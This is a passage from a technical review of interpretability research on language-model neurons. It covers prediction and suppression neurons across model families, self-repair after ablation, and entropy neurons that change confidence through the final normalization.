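Prediction neurons are most common about 85% of the way through the model, around layer 20 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium, and become rarer over the last tenth.

Lad and colleagues point out that the logit lens predictions approach the final output most steeply over the layers where prediction neurons are becoming more common. Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons than the later Phi models, and its predictions also approach the final output more slowly. The match is imperfect, because over the last tenth of the layers the predictions keep approaching the final output, sometimes even faster, while prediction neurons become rarer.

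Part of the match may come from the method, because the logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream, and prediction neurons are defined as neurons whose output weights line up with parts of the unembedding. The match alone doesn't show that prediction neurons cause most of the change, since attention and other neurons also write to the stream in those layers.

Prediction and suppression neurons are much more common in some model families than in others. In the best Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons. Lad and colleagues report that this is five to eight times the density in GPT-2 and three to seven times that in Pythia. They didn't isolate the cause of the difference.

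They also tested whether these neurons work as a group. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, passages of 24 tokens, half of which ended in a token with the suffix "-ing". They picked 32 prediction and suppression neurons linked to that suffix and recorded their activations one token before the end. Then they trained classifiers to predict from these activations whether an "-ing" token came next.

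The best single neurons for predicting "-ing" were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model's own predictions. Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model, which supports the idea that each neuron carries somewhat different evidence. But the comparison with the model favours the neuron-based classifiers, because they learned from examples where "-ing" was the answer half the time, while the model's predictions reflect how much rarer it is in ordinary text.

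The stages are averages, and their boundaries are approximate. Lad and colleagues note that one layer can take part in several stages and that individual tokens may follow a different course. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025) call the four stages a hypothesis in the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*.

### Newer models with gated neurons

Five of the 16 models, the Llama and Qwen ones, have gated neurons. Lad and colleagues use the sign of the skew to separate prediction neurons from suppression neurons, but in a gated neuron that sign is arbitrary. About half of the high-kurtosis gated neurons should therefore have positive skew regardless of their effect. For these five models, the counts can show where the neurons that act on a small set of tokens are, but not whether they promote or suppress those tokens. The evidence that suppression dominates in the last layers comes from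 the other 11 models, which have older designs.

Gerstner and Schütze found that prediction and suppression neurons are mostly in the final layers of OLMo-7B too, and that partition neurons follow the same pattern less consistently. They labeled about three prediction neurons for every suppression neuron. This ratio doesn't necessarily contradict the results for GPT-2, because it covers all 32 layers and depends on their unreliable rule for guessing the sign.

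Individual examples are more informative, because Gerstner and Schütze checked the activations on real text. They looked for the neurons with the clearest token sets, and all six of their main examples are in the last four layers. Three of them show how differently prediction neurons can work:

- Neuron 4737 in layer 28 promotes "review" when the stream already points towards "review". Its strongest activation, 13.75, came after the description of an e-book, just before the heading "Reviews".
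- Neuron 9766 in the same layer promotes "well". It reached 18.63 on the word "Oh", in a text that continued "Oh, well".
- Neuron 10900 in layer 29 promotes "these" when the stream points towards words like "today" and "nowadays" but not towards "these". It reached 12.79 after a remark about how quickly social media tools come and go. "These days" would have fitted there, although the sentence in fact ended.

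The first two neurons strengthen a prediction that is already present, and the third adds a new one. The strongest negative activations of all three were much weaker, between −2.2 and −3.7, so in practice they mostly promote tokens. Gerstner and Schütze chose them because they are clear examples, and a typical late neuron may be harder to describe.

The weights of most prediction and suppression neurons suggest that they do something less direct than strengthen or cancel an existing guess. Of the 1,729 such neurons in OLMo-7B, 1,029 have output weights that don't closely resemble either of their input weight vectors (absolute cosine similarity below 0.5). Only 83 belong to classes that write roughly what their input weights detect, and 275 to classes that write roughly the opposite.

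In the 12 gated models that Gerstner and Schütze studied, a neuron's input and output weights tend to point the same way in the early and middle layers and opposite ways in the last few. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that late neurons that remove what they detect may carry out residual sharpening. Like the gated models, GPT-2 has prediction and suppression neurons near the end, but its neurons with opposite input and output weights are mostly in the first quarter of the model.

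### Models that repeat their layers

In an ordinary transformer, a layer's position in the stack determines how close it is to the output. This isn't true of looped models, because they run the same block of layers several times before producing a prediction. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) used the weights to count prediction and suppression neurons in several looped models.

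Ouro, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, has 24 layers and repeats all of them. Its developers trained it with four passes, so a token goes through 96 layers' worth of computation. Other looped models also have layers that run only once, before and after the repeated block; those after it are called the coda. One such model, converted from an ordinary Llama, runs four layers, then repeats a block of six, then runs four more. With the 32 passes used in its training, that comes to 200 layers' worth of computation.

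Ouro has prediction and suppression neurons inside its repeated block. The other looped models mostly leave these neurons to the coda.

A neuron has the same output weights on every pass, so Ouro's prediction neurons can push towards particular tokens at the end of the first pass, even though three passes remain. The next pass then starts from a residual stream that already resembles a next-token prediction. Blayney and colleagues found signs of this when they used the logit lens on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In the later passes, accuracy fell in the early layers and then recovered, as if the model moved away from its prediction and then formed a new one.

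At least two things could explain the difference. Ouro has no coda, so its prediction neurons must be in the layers it repeats. Its developers also trained it on the summed losses of several passes, so the end of a pass could serve directly as an output. Both explanations suggest that these neurons form next to an output rather than at a fixed fraction of the total computation. In the converted Llama, the coda is only the last 2% of the computation at 32 passes, so a peak at 85% of depth wouldn't make sense there.

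The converted Llama is weaker evidence than a looped model trained from scratch, because its coda probably inherited its neurons from the original model. Its neurons are also gated, so the sign of the skew again doesn't show whether they promote or suppress tokens. Blayney and colleagues treat the neuron counts as a side result, since weights can't show how a layer's behaviour changes from one pass to the next.

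### What interventions have tested

Nearly everything known about where these neurons are comes from analyzing their weights. The "-ing" experiment and the OLMo examples also use recorded activations, which show when a neuron fires but not what would happen without it. Gurnee and colleagues changed some neurons' activations, but to study entropy neurons and neurons that switch attention heads off. Gerstner and Schütze left ablations to future work.

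When Lad and colleagues deleted a layer or swapped two neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, the models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy at picking the top token. Accuracy fell most for layers near the start or end of the model. Deleting one layer of GPT-2 Medium removes 4,096 neurons and 16 attention heads, so the result is weak evidence about the prediction neurons among them. Still, the small losses in the second half of the model suggest that no single layer's prediction neurons are essential there.

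In another experiment, they ran a block of five layers twice. Repeating blocks from the second half of the model made the final prediction more confident, and repeating layers at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved results on some benchmarks. They take this as support for residual sharpening. But repeating promotion would also make the model more confident, and repeating attention might too, so the experiment can't show that suppression neurons are responsible.

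The closest thing to a direct test of promotion is still the 2022 experiment in which Geva and colleagues made GPT-2 less toxic by forcing ten neurons to stay active. But they chose the neurons by reading each one's top tokens, without a kurtosis cutoff, and the experiment doesn't show how much a typical prediction neuron contributes when the model runs normally.

This gap matters more for prediction neurons than for suppression neurons because prediction neurons are usually in earlier layers. In GPT-2 XL, their peak at 85% of depth falls around layer 41 of 48, so seven later layers can still change the effect of a neuron's output there. The weights of a typical prediction neuron therefore show only its direct effect on the logits, without those later changes. A suppression neuron in the last layer can affect the logits only directly, so its weights are a good guide to which tokens it suppresses.

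## Why would a model suppress tokens that it has just promoted?

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years is much more likely to be active just before a year such as "1970" than elsewhere, even though lowering those logits makes the prediction worse.

They guess that the neuron fires when a year is plausible but not certain. Suppressing years could then help the model, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 positions in a text come just before a year, and the neuron fires at 200 positions, 80 of which come before a year. It is then active before 80% of the years and only 1.2% of the other tokens, but a year follows only 40% of the time when it is active. If the model would otherwise have given years a combined probability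 of 60% at those 200 positions, lowering that to 40% reduces its average loss on predicting whether the next token is a year from 0.75 to 0.67. Its predictions get worse at the 80 positions before a year but better at the other 120.

So the firing pattern is compatible with a useful neuron. It doesn't show that the model would be overconfident about years without it.

### Many neurons with different errors

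GPT-2 Medium has many neurons that promote years and many that suppress them. Gurnee and colleagues take this and the firing pattern as evidence for an ensemble hypothesis, in which the neurons' errors are partly independent, so together they give a more robust and better calibrated estimate of whether a year comes next.

Suppose the logits of year tokens should rise by 2. If one neuron provides the whole increase, with a typical error of 2, the result is often badly wrong. If four neurons provide 0.5 each, with independent typical errors of 0.5, the total is still 2 but its typical error is only 1. With sixteen neurons and proportionally smaller contributions and errors, the typical error of the total is 0.5.

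This explains why a model would use many neurons, but not why some of them would suppress the token. Six promoters and two suppressors of the same size also add up to +2, but their typical error is 1.4, which is larger than the error of four promoters alone. Suppressors become useful when the promoters share an error, because subtraction can remove a shared error and averaging can't. In the next example, the promoters respond to specific signs of a year, but also to any context where a four-digit number is likely.

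| What comes next | Promoters add | Suppressors subtract | Net push on years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Another four-digit number | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A word | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Since most text consists of words, these suppressors would be active far more often before years than before other tokens, as in GPT-2. Without them, the odds of a year would be about 20 times too high before other four-digit numbers. But the suppressors would be unnecessary if the promoters responded only to signs specific to years, so the ensemble hypothesis needs an explanation for why the promoters stay imperfect. Perhaps the promoters come earlier in the model, before attention has gathered all the relevant context.

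### Overconfidence, weak candidates and leftover information

Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that suppression neurons sharpen the distribution or make it better calibrated, which can be opposite changes. In the earlier example, with logits of 2 for "Paris", 1 for "the" and 0 for "located", the entropy was 0.83. Lowering the logit for "Paris" by 1 raises the entropy to 1.02, while lowering the logit for "the" by 1 reduces it to 0.67. A suppression neuron can therefore correct overconfidence by suppressing the most likely tokens, or sharpen the prediction by suppressing less likely ones.

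Lad and colleagues describe the final stage as the removal of "obsolete features that add noise to the prediction". So suppression might also clear out information that the model no longer needs, such as the identity of the current token. Clearing it in the middle of the model could make room for other information. The last layer has no later layers to use that room, so clearing information there can help only if it was distorting the logits.

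Their layer swaps give mixed evidence for sharpening. When they swapped the last two layers of Pythia models, the output became extremely uncertain, as one might expect if the last layer sharpens the prediction. But GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions after the same swap, even though they also have many suppression neurons at the end.

### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

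If suppression neurons reverse an earlier prediction, this might be visible in their weights. For example, a neuron could detect the direction of "review" in the residual stream and write the opposite direction. Gerstner and Schütze look for this pattern by calculating the cosine similarity between a neuron's input and output weights. They call a neuron an enrichment neuron if it writes roughly the direction it detects, and a depletion neuron if it writes roughly the opposite direction.

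A gated neuron has two vectors that read from the stream, so the method uses two cosines, with a cutoff of 0.5. For the gate, only the absolute value of the cosine matters, because its sign is arbitrary, like that of the skew. In a conditional enrichment or depletion neuron, the gate detects something other than what the neuron adjusts. For example, it might detect that a verb is likely, so that the neuron adjusts "review" only then. The table shows all six classes and how OLMo-7B's neurons are distributed among them.

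| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | Size of cos(w_gate, w_out) | Prediction neurons | Suppression neurons | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 21 | 0 | 260 |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 62 | 0 | 122,347 |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 187 | 0 | 847 |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 87 | 1 | 12,483 |
| Proportional change | in between | above 0.5 | 136 | 206 | 23,942 |
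| Orthogonal output | in between | below 0.5 | 826 | 203 | 192,377 |

Gerstner and Schütze found the shift from aligned to opposite weights in all 12 of their models. The median of cos(w_in, w_out) is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last few. In Llama-3.2-3B, up to half of the neurons in layers 7 to 11 write along a direction that they read, and most of these are conditional enrichment neurons.

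Suppression neurons don't seem to cause the negative values at the end, since only one of the 410 in OLMo is a depletion neuron of either kind. Even if every promotion and suppression label were wrong, depletion neurons would make up less than a sixth of the neurons with a clear token set. Depletion and suppression both become more common near the end of OLMo, but mostly in different neurons. They seem to be separate in GPT-2 as well, since its neurons with nearly opposite input and output weights are mostly in early layers and, as Gurnee and colleagues found, active on most tokens.

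Neuron 9634 in OLMo's last layer, a depletion neuron for "again", shows how hard it is to give a neuron a single purpose. Its strongest activation suppressed "again" just before a sentence that began with "Meanwhile", and other strong positive activations often come before "meanwhile" or "instead". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron stops the model from predicting the somewhat similar "again" along with these words, which would be a case of removing a weak candidate. After "once", however, the gate is slightly negative, which reverses the neuron's effect and promotes "again". The neuron also promotes "again" in some unrelated text, perhaps because the residual stream points away from "again" there and the neuron partly undoes this.

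Neuron 10972, one layer earlier, is a proportional change neuron. Its gate opens if the stream points away from "when". The neuron then promotes "when" if the stream also points towards words to do with time, and otherwise lowers it further. Its strongest suppression came at the end of a sentence about enjoying the rest of the new year, where the next word was "You". Here, the neuron lowers a token that was already unlikely, so it isn't reversing an earlier prediction. About half of the suppression neurons in OLMo are also proportional change neurons, but they may not all work this way.

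### Removing the current token

The clearest evidence that models clear out the current token comes from the early layers. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of models with up to 66 billion parameters. In the first half of these models' layers, they found neurons that fire only on a few related tokens. The largest model has 5,351 of these token detectors. More than 80% of the detectors suppress the tokens that trigger them. For example, one fires on "weather", promotes "patterns" and "conditions", and suppresses "weather" itself.

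This differs from suppressing a token the model has just promoted, because "weather" is the current input, not a prediction. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model explicitly removes the current token's identity. But a word rarely follows itself, so lowering "weather" also helps predict the next token. Their result fits clearing well but doesn't rule out that the neurons are simply predicting.

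*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect between whole layers. In five of seven model families, the contributions that neighbouring layers added to the residual stream had an average cosine of about −0.2, whereas unrelated directions in a space that large would have a cosine close to zero. The MLPs caused most of this reversal. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and strengthened others by about half.

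Patrawala and colleagues propose that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer uses more context to remove the wrong ones. For example, the candidates at the end of "1,808,202" might be "hundred", "thousand" and "million". They didn't test this directly, but they point out that the model clearing information it has already used is a poor explanation for such quick reversals, because only one layer would be able to use the information before it was removed.

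Suppression neurons probably don't produce this effect, though. It is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. It is also absent from GPT-2 and Phi, even though Gurnee and colleagues described suppression neurons in GPT-2 and Lad and colleagues found them in the Phi models.

### What happens when a promoter is missing

Interventions give better evidence that suppression depends on earlier promotion. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter language model 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. Late MLPs often lowered the logit of the model's top token, but they lowered it less when the attention layer that had promoted the token was replaced in this way. A later attention layer also tended to promote the token more than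 before. These effects were strongest around the middle of the model, where together they made up for about 70% of the lost logit.

Later parts of a model can therefore seem to repair damage just by suppressing less. If an attention layer adds 2 to a logit and a later MLP subtracts 1.4 in response, removing the attention layer also removes the subtraction, so it lowers the logit by only 0.6. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from MLPs suppressing the token less.

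The MLPs were suppressing the token that the model was about to give as its answer, not a weak candidate or leftover information, so correcting overconfidence fits best of the explanations above. But McGrath and colleagues measured only the top token, and they left open whether looking at more tokens would show that the MLPs were recalibrating the prediction.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) repeated this kind of experiment with single attention heads on ordinary text and traced the compensation to individual neurons. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If replacing a head removes a direct contribution of 1 but the logit falls by only 0.7, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was usually incomplete, but it varied a lot between tokens and sometimes exceeded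 the head's original contribution.

A few neurons in the final MLP did much of the compensating. Rushing and Nanda replaced one head in Llama-7B and looked at the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. In over 40% of these cases, a single neuron out of the layer's 11,008 made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution. Often, the neuron that compensated most had been suppressing the correct token and now suppressed it less. Many other neurons changed slightly, with effects that largely cancelled.

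Different neurons compensated on different texts. For the head that Rushing and Nanda examined in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens. They suggest that the compensating neurons could be suppression neurons, since a neuron that suppresses only years would have no effect when the model predicts a name.

Some of the compensation, however, involves no suppression. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalization scales up all the other contributions. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 1, and removing it scales up everything else by 2%. The other contributions then add up to 14.28 instead of 14, so the logit falls by 0.72 instead of 1. The normalization makes up for 28% of the loss, although no neuron has reacted. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect averages around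 30% of a head's direct contribution across many layers, but they call the figure rough.

They first assumed that self-repair was a dedicated mechanism, but the normalization effect made them more doubtful. Self-repair could also be a by-product of each layer adjusting the current prediction towards the right answer. A neuron that normally corrects an exaggerated prediction has less to correct when the component that promotes the token is missing. Some heads don't fit this account. For example, heads that track the previous token don't seem to be repaired.

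Models seem to learn a simple habit of copying names before they learn to correct it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied an attention head that lowers the logit of a repeated name. During training, the models' accuracy at choosing between names fell below chance while this suppression was still weak, and recovered around when it became strong. In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, replacing the head's output with its average cut the preference for the right name from 3.79 to 1.13 logits, although the model still chose correctly 78% of the time. GPT-2's handling of years might have developed in a similar way, but a result about one kind of attention head isn't enough to establish that.

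### How to test the explanations

The late MLP results favour overconfidence correction, but they don't show that the neurons involved are suppression neurons. A more direct test would be to take a last-layer suppression neuron, such as one that suppresses years, and change how strongly earlier layers promote years while keeping the text the same. If the neuron corrects the model's predictions, its activation should follow that change. One could then mean-ablate the neuron and compare the predicted probability of years with how often they actually come next.

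| Explanation | Does promoting years more strongly activate the neuron? | Expected result of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with independent errors | Very little, because the neuron uses its own evidence | Slightly larger errors in both directions |
| Correcting overconfidence | Yes | Predicted probabilities of years are too high |
| Removing weak candidates | Yes, mainly when another token is in the lead | Years take probability from the leading token |
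| Clearing the current token | No, because the neuron responds to the input | Traces of the current token distort the logits |

More than one answer could be right, even for the same neuron, so the results should be split by whether years are the leading prediction. The comparison must also exclude the change that ablation causes in the normalization's divisor. One way is to use the modified GPT-2 models from Baroni and colleagues, which divide by a fixed number and whose loss on filtered text is only about 0.03 to 0.1 higher than the best comparison model's. In those models, ablating a last-layer neuron removes only its direct effect on the logits. Fine-tuning may have altered the neuron, so one would first need to check that it still suppresses years and fires before them.

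## How can a neuron change confidence while barely changing the logits?

A suppression neuron can make a model less confident, but only about the tokens it suppresses, so a model overconfident about years, names and punctuation would need different neurons for each. An entropy neuron can lower confidence in any prediction. Its output vector adds almost nothing to any logit, but it makes the residual stream longer, so the final normalization divides the stream by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

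### From regularizers to entropy neurons

In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) came across neurons like this while building a tool that draws a GPT model's computation as a graph. The same neurons appeared in many of the graphs. To check this, they ran GPT-2 Medium on 100 factual prompts such as "The capital of Norway is". In each of the last six layers, at least one of the 4,096 neurons was among the 100 most active more than 85% of the time.

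These neurons had exceptionally long output vectors, but the logit lens turned those vectors into unusually even distributions over the vocabulary. In each layer, at least one of these neurons had function words as its top tokens, which would have been wrong answers to all the prompts. Katz and Belinkov called them regularization neurons and guessed that they add a roughly constant bias to the residual stream, but didn't test this by changing the activations.

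Gurnee and colleagues found their example by examining the neurons with the largest weights. Most were uninteresting, and many fired only on the marker that opens a text. One exception was L23.945, the neuron in GPT-2 Medium with the 15th largest weights but the lowest logit variance. (The name means neuron 945 in layer 23, which is the last layer because the numbering starts at 0.)

Stolfo and colleagues treat the neurons from the two discoveries as one class. That is plausible for the last layer, although the neurons Katz and Belinkov found in layers 18 to 22 could also act through later layers. But the two explanations differ. Mean ablation would have no effect on a neuron that only added a constant, because the constant would stay in place. A neuron can be active on every text and still vary in strength, and the explanation Gurnee and colleagues proposed depends on this variation.

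### How a longer residual stream lowers confidence

Let r be the final residual stream without the neuron's output, and c the vector that the neuron adds. The divisor is s without c and s′ with it. After folding the normalization's learned scale into W_U, the logits are:

- without the neuron: W_U r / s + b
- with the neuron: W_U (r + c) / s′ + b

Here b is the fixed vector that LayerNorm's learned bias adds. RMSNorm has no such bias, so b is zero in models that use it.

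Now suppose that c lies in the near-null space, the few directions that the unembedding shrinks almost to nothing. Then W_U c is close to zero, and the second line becomes:

logits with the neuron ≈ (s/s′) × (W_U r / s) + b

Apart from b, the neuron multiplies every logit by the same number, s/s′. The divisor is proportional to the length of the stream (after centring, in LayerNorm, and ignoring the tiny ε), so:

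s′/s = |r + c| / |r| = √(|r|² + 2 r·c + |c|²) / |r|

If r and c are at right angles, the middle term disappears and this is Pythagoras' theorem. For simplicity, suppose b is zero, and r has length 10 and gives logits of 4 for "Paris", 2 for "the" and 0 for "located". The neuron adds a near-null vector of length 17.3 at right angles to r. The stream's length becomes √(100 + 300) = 20, so the divisor doubles and the logits halve.

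| Next token | Logit without the neuron | Probability | Loss if it comes next | Logit with the neuron | Probability | Loss if it comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| the | 2 | 0.12 | 2.14 | 1 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| located | 0 | 0.02 | 4.14 | 0 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

The entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and "Paris" remains the most likely token. Whether this improves the model's predictions depends on how often "Paris" is right in contexts like this one. If the three tokens follow 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, the neuron lowers the average loss from 0.94 to 0.81. If the original probabilities were correct, the neuron raises the average loss from 0.44 to 0.56.

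Gurnee and colleagues compare this to raising the temperature, the number that a text-generation program divides every logit by before applying softmax. A temperature of 2 has the same effect as the neuron in the example. Unlike the temperature, which a user normally sets once for a whole text, a neuron's activation can change from token to token.

The added vector has to be long to have much effect. In the next table, r stays at length 10 and the length of the near-null vector varies.

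| Length of the added vector | Length of the stream | Logits multiplied by | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 10.05 | 0.995 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 17.3 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

A vector a tenth as long as r has almost no effect. This would explain why L23.945 has such large output weights, though a neuron with smaller weights could write an equally long vector if its activation were larger.

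The ranking of the tokens can still change a little, for two reasons. First, the neuron doesn't rescale LayerNorm's learned bias. Suppose "Paris" gets its whole logit of 4 from the stream, while "the" gets 1 from the stream and 2 from the bias, for a logit of 3. Doubling the divisor lowers "Paris" to 2 and "the" to 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so "the" now ranks higher. Second, W_U c is only approximately zero, so the neuron also has a small direct effect on some logits. Only the second reason applies to models with RMSNorm.

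### Neurons that raise confidence

Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron one layer earlier, L22.2882, that writes in nearly the opposite direction to L23.945 (the cosine similarity between their output weights is −0.886). Random directions in GPT-2 Medium's 1,024-dimensional stream typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.03 in magnitude, so this is very unlikely to be an accident. The two vectors don't cancel completely, since if each neuron wrote a vector of length 10, the sum would still have length 4.8.

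A neuron that writes in the opposite direction raises confidence only if the stream already has a near-null component for it to cancel. In the example, the first neuron adds a near-null vector of length 17.3, which brings the stream's length to 20. A second neuron that adds the exact opposite vector returns the length to 10 and the logits to 4, 2 and 0. But if the stream had no near-null component, the second neuron's vector would lengthen it from 10 to 20 and make the model less confident.

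So L22.2882 can raise confidence on average only if the stream usually has a component along the direction that L23.945 writes. The constant bias that Katz and Belinkov guessed at could be useful because it would let neurons adjust confidence in both directions and make small adjustments more effective. If the stream has a readable part of length 10 and a near-null part of length 10, adding 1 to the near-null part lengthens the whole stream by 5%, compared with only 0.5% if the near-null part started at zero.

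When Gurnee and colleagues set L22.2882 to higher activations, the divisor and the average entropy both fell, so they call it an anti-entropy neuron. In GPT-2 Small they found a pair of neurons with even stronger effects. They suggest that models may have one or more directions for overall uncertainty, with different neurons pushing either way along them. The evidence for L22.2882 is less direct than for L23.945, because the attention and MLP of layer 23 also read its output and could contribute to the change.

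They also noticed cases where raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy, and concluded that the true mechanism may be more complicated. Shrinking the logits can't produce this result by itself. If z is the list of logits and λ the number that multiplies it, entropy changes with λ at a rate of:

dH/dλ = −λ × (variance of z under the model's own probabilities)

This is never positive, so a smaller λ can only raise the entropy or leave it unchanged. A drop in entropy must come from LayerNorm's bias, from the neuron's small direct effect, or from the neuron shortening the stream. The neuron would shorten the stream if the near-null part pointed the other way at that token, for example because L22.2882 was very active. It is still unknown which of these explains the cases.

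### Fixing the activation

To test their explanation, Gurnee and colleagues fixed L23.945's activation at several values in turn and ran the model on text each time. They recorded the divisor, the rank of the true next token, the entropy and the loss. For comparison, they did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers, excluding any in the top tenth for weight size or the bottom tenth for logit variance.

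Increasing the activation raised the divisor steeply and the entropy with it, while the true next token mostly kept its rank. The random neurons had much smaller effects. The loss could fall or rise, depending on whether the model had been too confident or not confident enough.

The random neurons are a weak control for the change in the divisor, because none had weights as large as those of L23.945, and any neuron that writes a very long vector will usually lengthen the stream. A better control would be a neuron with equally large weights and an ordinary logit effect. Such a neuron should increase the divisor but also reorder the tokens, so the stable ranking is stronger evidence than the size of the change in the divisor.

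Gurnee and colleagues also point out that the experiment only shows what would happen if the neuron took certain values. It doesn't show that the model uses the neuron to express uncertainty, because the neuron might rarely take those values when high entropy would be appropriate.

### Holding the divisor still

Stolfo and colleagues measured what these neurons do at their natural activations, and how much of the effect goes through the divisor. They picked six last-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small with large weights and low logit variance, and compared them with 100 random neurons. They ran the model on 25,600 tokens of web text and did the following for each neuron:

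1. Run the model normally and record the loss, the final stream x and its divisor.
2. Apply mean ablation to the neuron, and call the resulting stream x⁻.
3. Calculate the loss for x⁻ with the divisor that x⁻ would normally have.
4. Calculate the loss for x⁻ again, but with the divisor from step 1.

This gives two measures:

- total effect = average of |loss in step 1 − loss in step 3|
- direct effect = average of |loss in step 1 − loss in step 4|

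In the "Paris" example, if the neuron's average activation is zero, ablation removes the whole vector of length 17.3. The divisor drops from 20 to 10 (leaving out a constant factor), the logits double, and the loss on "Paris" falls from 0.41 to 0.14. This change counts towards the total effect. If the divisor is held at 20, removing the vector doesn't change the logits, so the direct effect is zero. The two effects would be almost equal for a neuron that only raises the logit of "Paris" and barely lengthens the stream.

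For the 100 random neurons, Stolfo and colleagues found no significant difference between total and direct effect. For the six entropy neurons the difference was large, and in some cases the direct effect was a small fraction of the total. This difference is the strongest evidence for the mechanism, because the two calculations remove the same vector from the stream and differ only in the divisor.

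To compare neurons across models, they used the fraction

1 − direct effect / total effect

which is close to 1 when nearly all of a neuron's effect goes through the normalization. They preferred this to measuring the normalization's effect on its own. A neuron with large weights that strongly promotes one token could also change the divisor a lot, but its direct effect would be large too, so the fraction would stay low.

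The normalization accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Gemma 2B and two Pythia models. Most of the effect in Gemma 2B and the Pythia models must therefore come from changing particular logits, even though the neurons write largely to directions that the unembedding shrinks. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training settings are responsible, but they didn't work out which ones.

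Both measures use the size of the change in loss, so they don't show whether the neuron makes the model more or less confident. To measure the effect on confidence, Stolfo and colleagues ablated last-layer neurons in Llama 2 7B on 4,000 tokens and recorded how much the entropy changed and how often the model's top token changed. Ablating the neurons whose effect depended most on the normalization could change the entropy substantially but rarely changed the top token.

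### Removing the normalization

Baroni and colleagues tested the mechanism by removing the normalization it depends on. They used their GPT-2 models with fixed divisors, each set to the average over many tokens. Changing every normalization at once would have ruined a model, so they changed one at a time and kept training in between. In GPT-2 Medium, this took 500 training steps of about 518,000 tokens each. They also trained a control model for the same number of steps with its normalization intact.

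They then ranked the last-layer neurons by weight size divided by logit variance. The same three neurons (1083, 1108 and 3144) ranked highest in the original GPT-2 Medium, the control and the modified model. These neuron numbers are for OpenAI's GPT-2, whereas L23.945 is in one of the replicas that Gurnee and colleagues used.

Next, they mean-ablated the three neurons on 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens. In the original model, ablating all three lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the average loss by only 0.1%. The effects were smaller in the control model. In the modified model, neither the entropy nor the loss changed measurably.

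The neurons may still matter for individual predictions even though they change the average loss only slightly. If a model's confidence is about right on average, slightly raising or lowering the temperature makes some predictions better and others worse by nearly the same total amount, so the average loss barely changes. The entropy, however, changes with every small adjustment.

Algebra alone would lead us to expect almost no effect in the modified model, because a fixed divisor leaves only the direct route, and Baroni and colleagues had chosen neurons for which that route is weak. The experiment does rule out that the neurons acquired another use during the extra training. Training could have changed the unembedding so that their directions affected the logits directly, but the neurons kept their large weights and low logit variance.

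Removing the normalization also made GPT-2 Medium more confident, lowering its mean entropy from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues found that its expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034. For the original model, the paper reports an error of 0.0019 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. Since 0.0019 lies far outside that interval, it is probably a misprint for 0.019. If so, the error rose by a factor of 1.8, not the factor of 18 that the printed number implies.

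The loss of the entropy neurons doesn't explain the whole drop in entropy. The drop of 0.33 is 11.5% of the original entropy, while ablating the top three neurons in the original model lowers it by a little over 3%. The comparison isn't exact, because there may be weaker entropy neurons beyond the top three and mean ablation leaves each neuron's average contribution in place. But Baroni and colleagues also think the increase in overconfidence is too large for the neurons to be the only cause. The experiment removed the normalization before every attention and MLP part as well as the final one, and they suggest that these parts now receive inputs of more varied sizes, which may make them worse at representing uncertainty.

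A further check on GPT-2 Small supports this. Ablating the top three neurons in the control model lowered its entropy to about the same value as the modified model's, 2.785. The modified model's loss was still about 0.06, or 2%, higher, so the ablation reproduced its average confidence but not its worse predictions.

Some of the change may also come from the extra training. In GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family, entropy was 2.396 originally, 2.358 in the control and 2.381 in the modified model. The extra training alone lowered entropy by more than the full procedure did. The calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025, so removing the normalization doesn't always cause the large increase in confidence seen in GPT-2 Medium.

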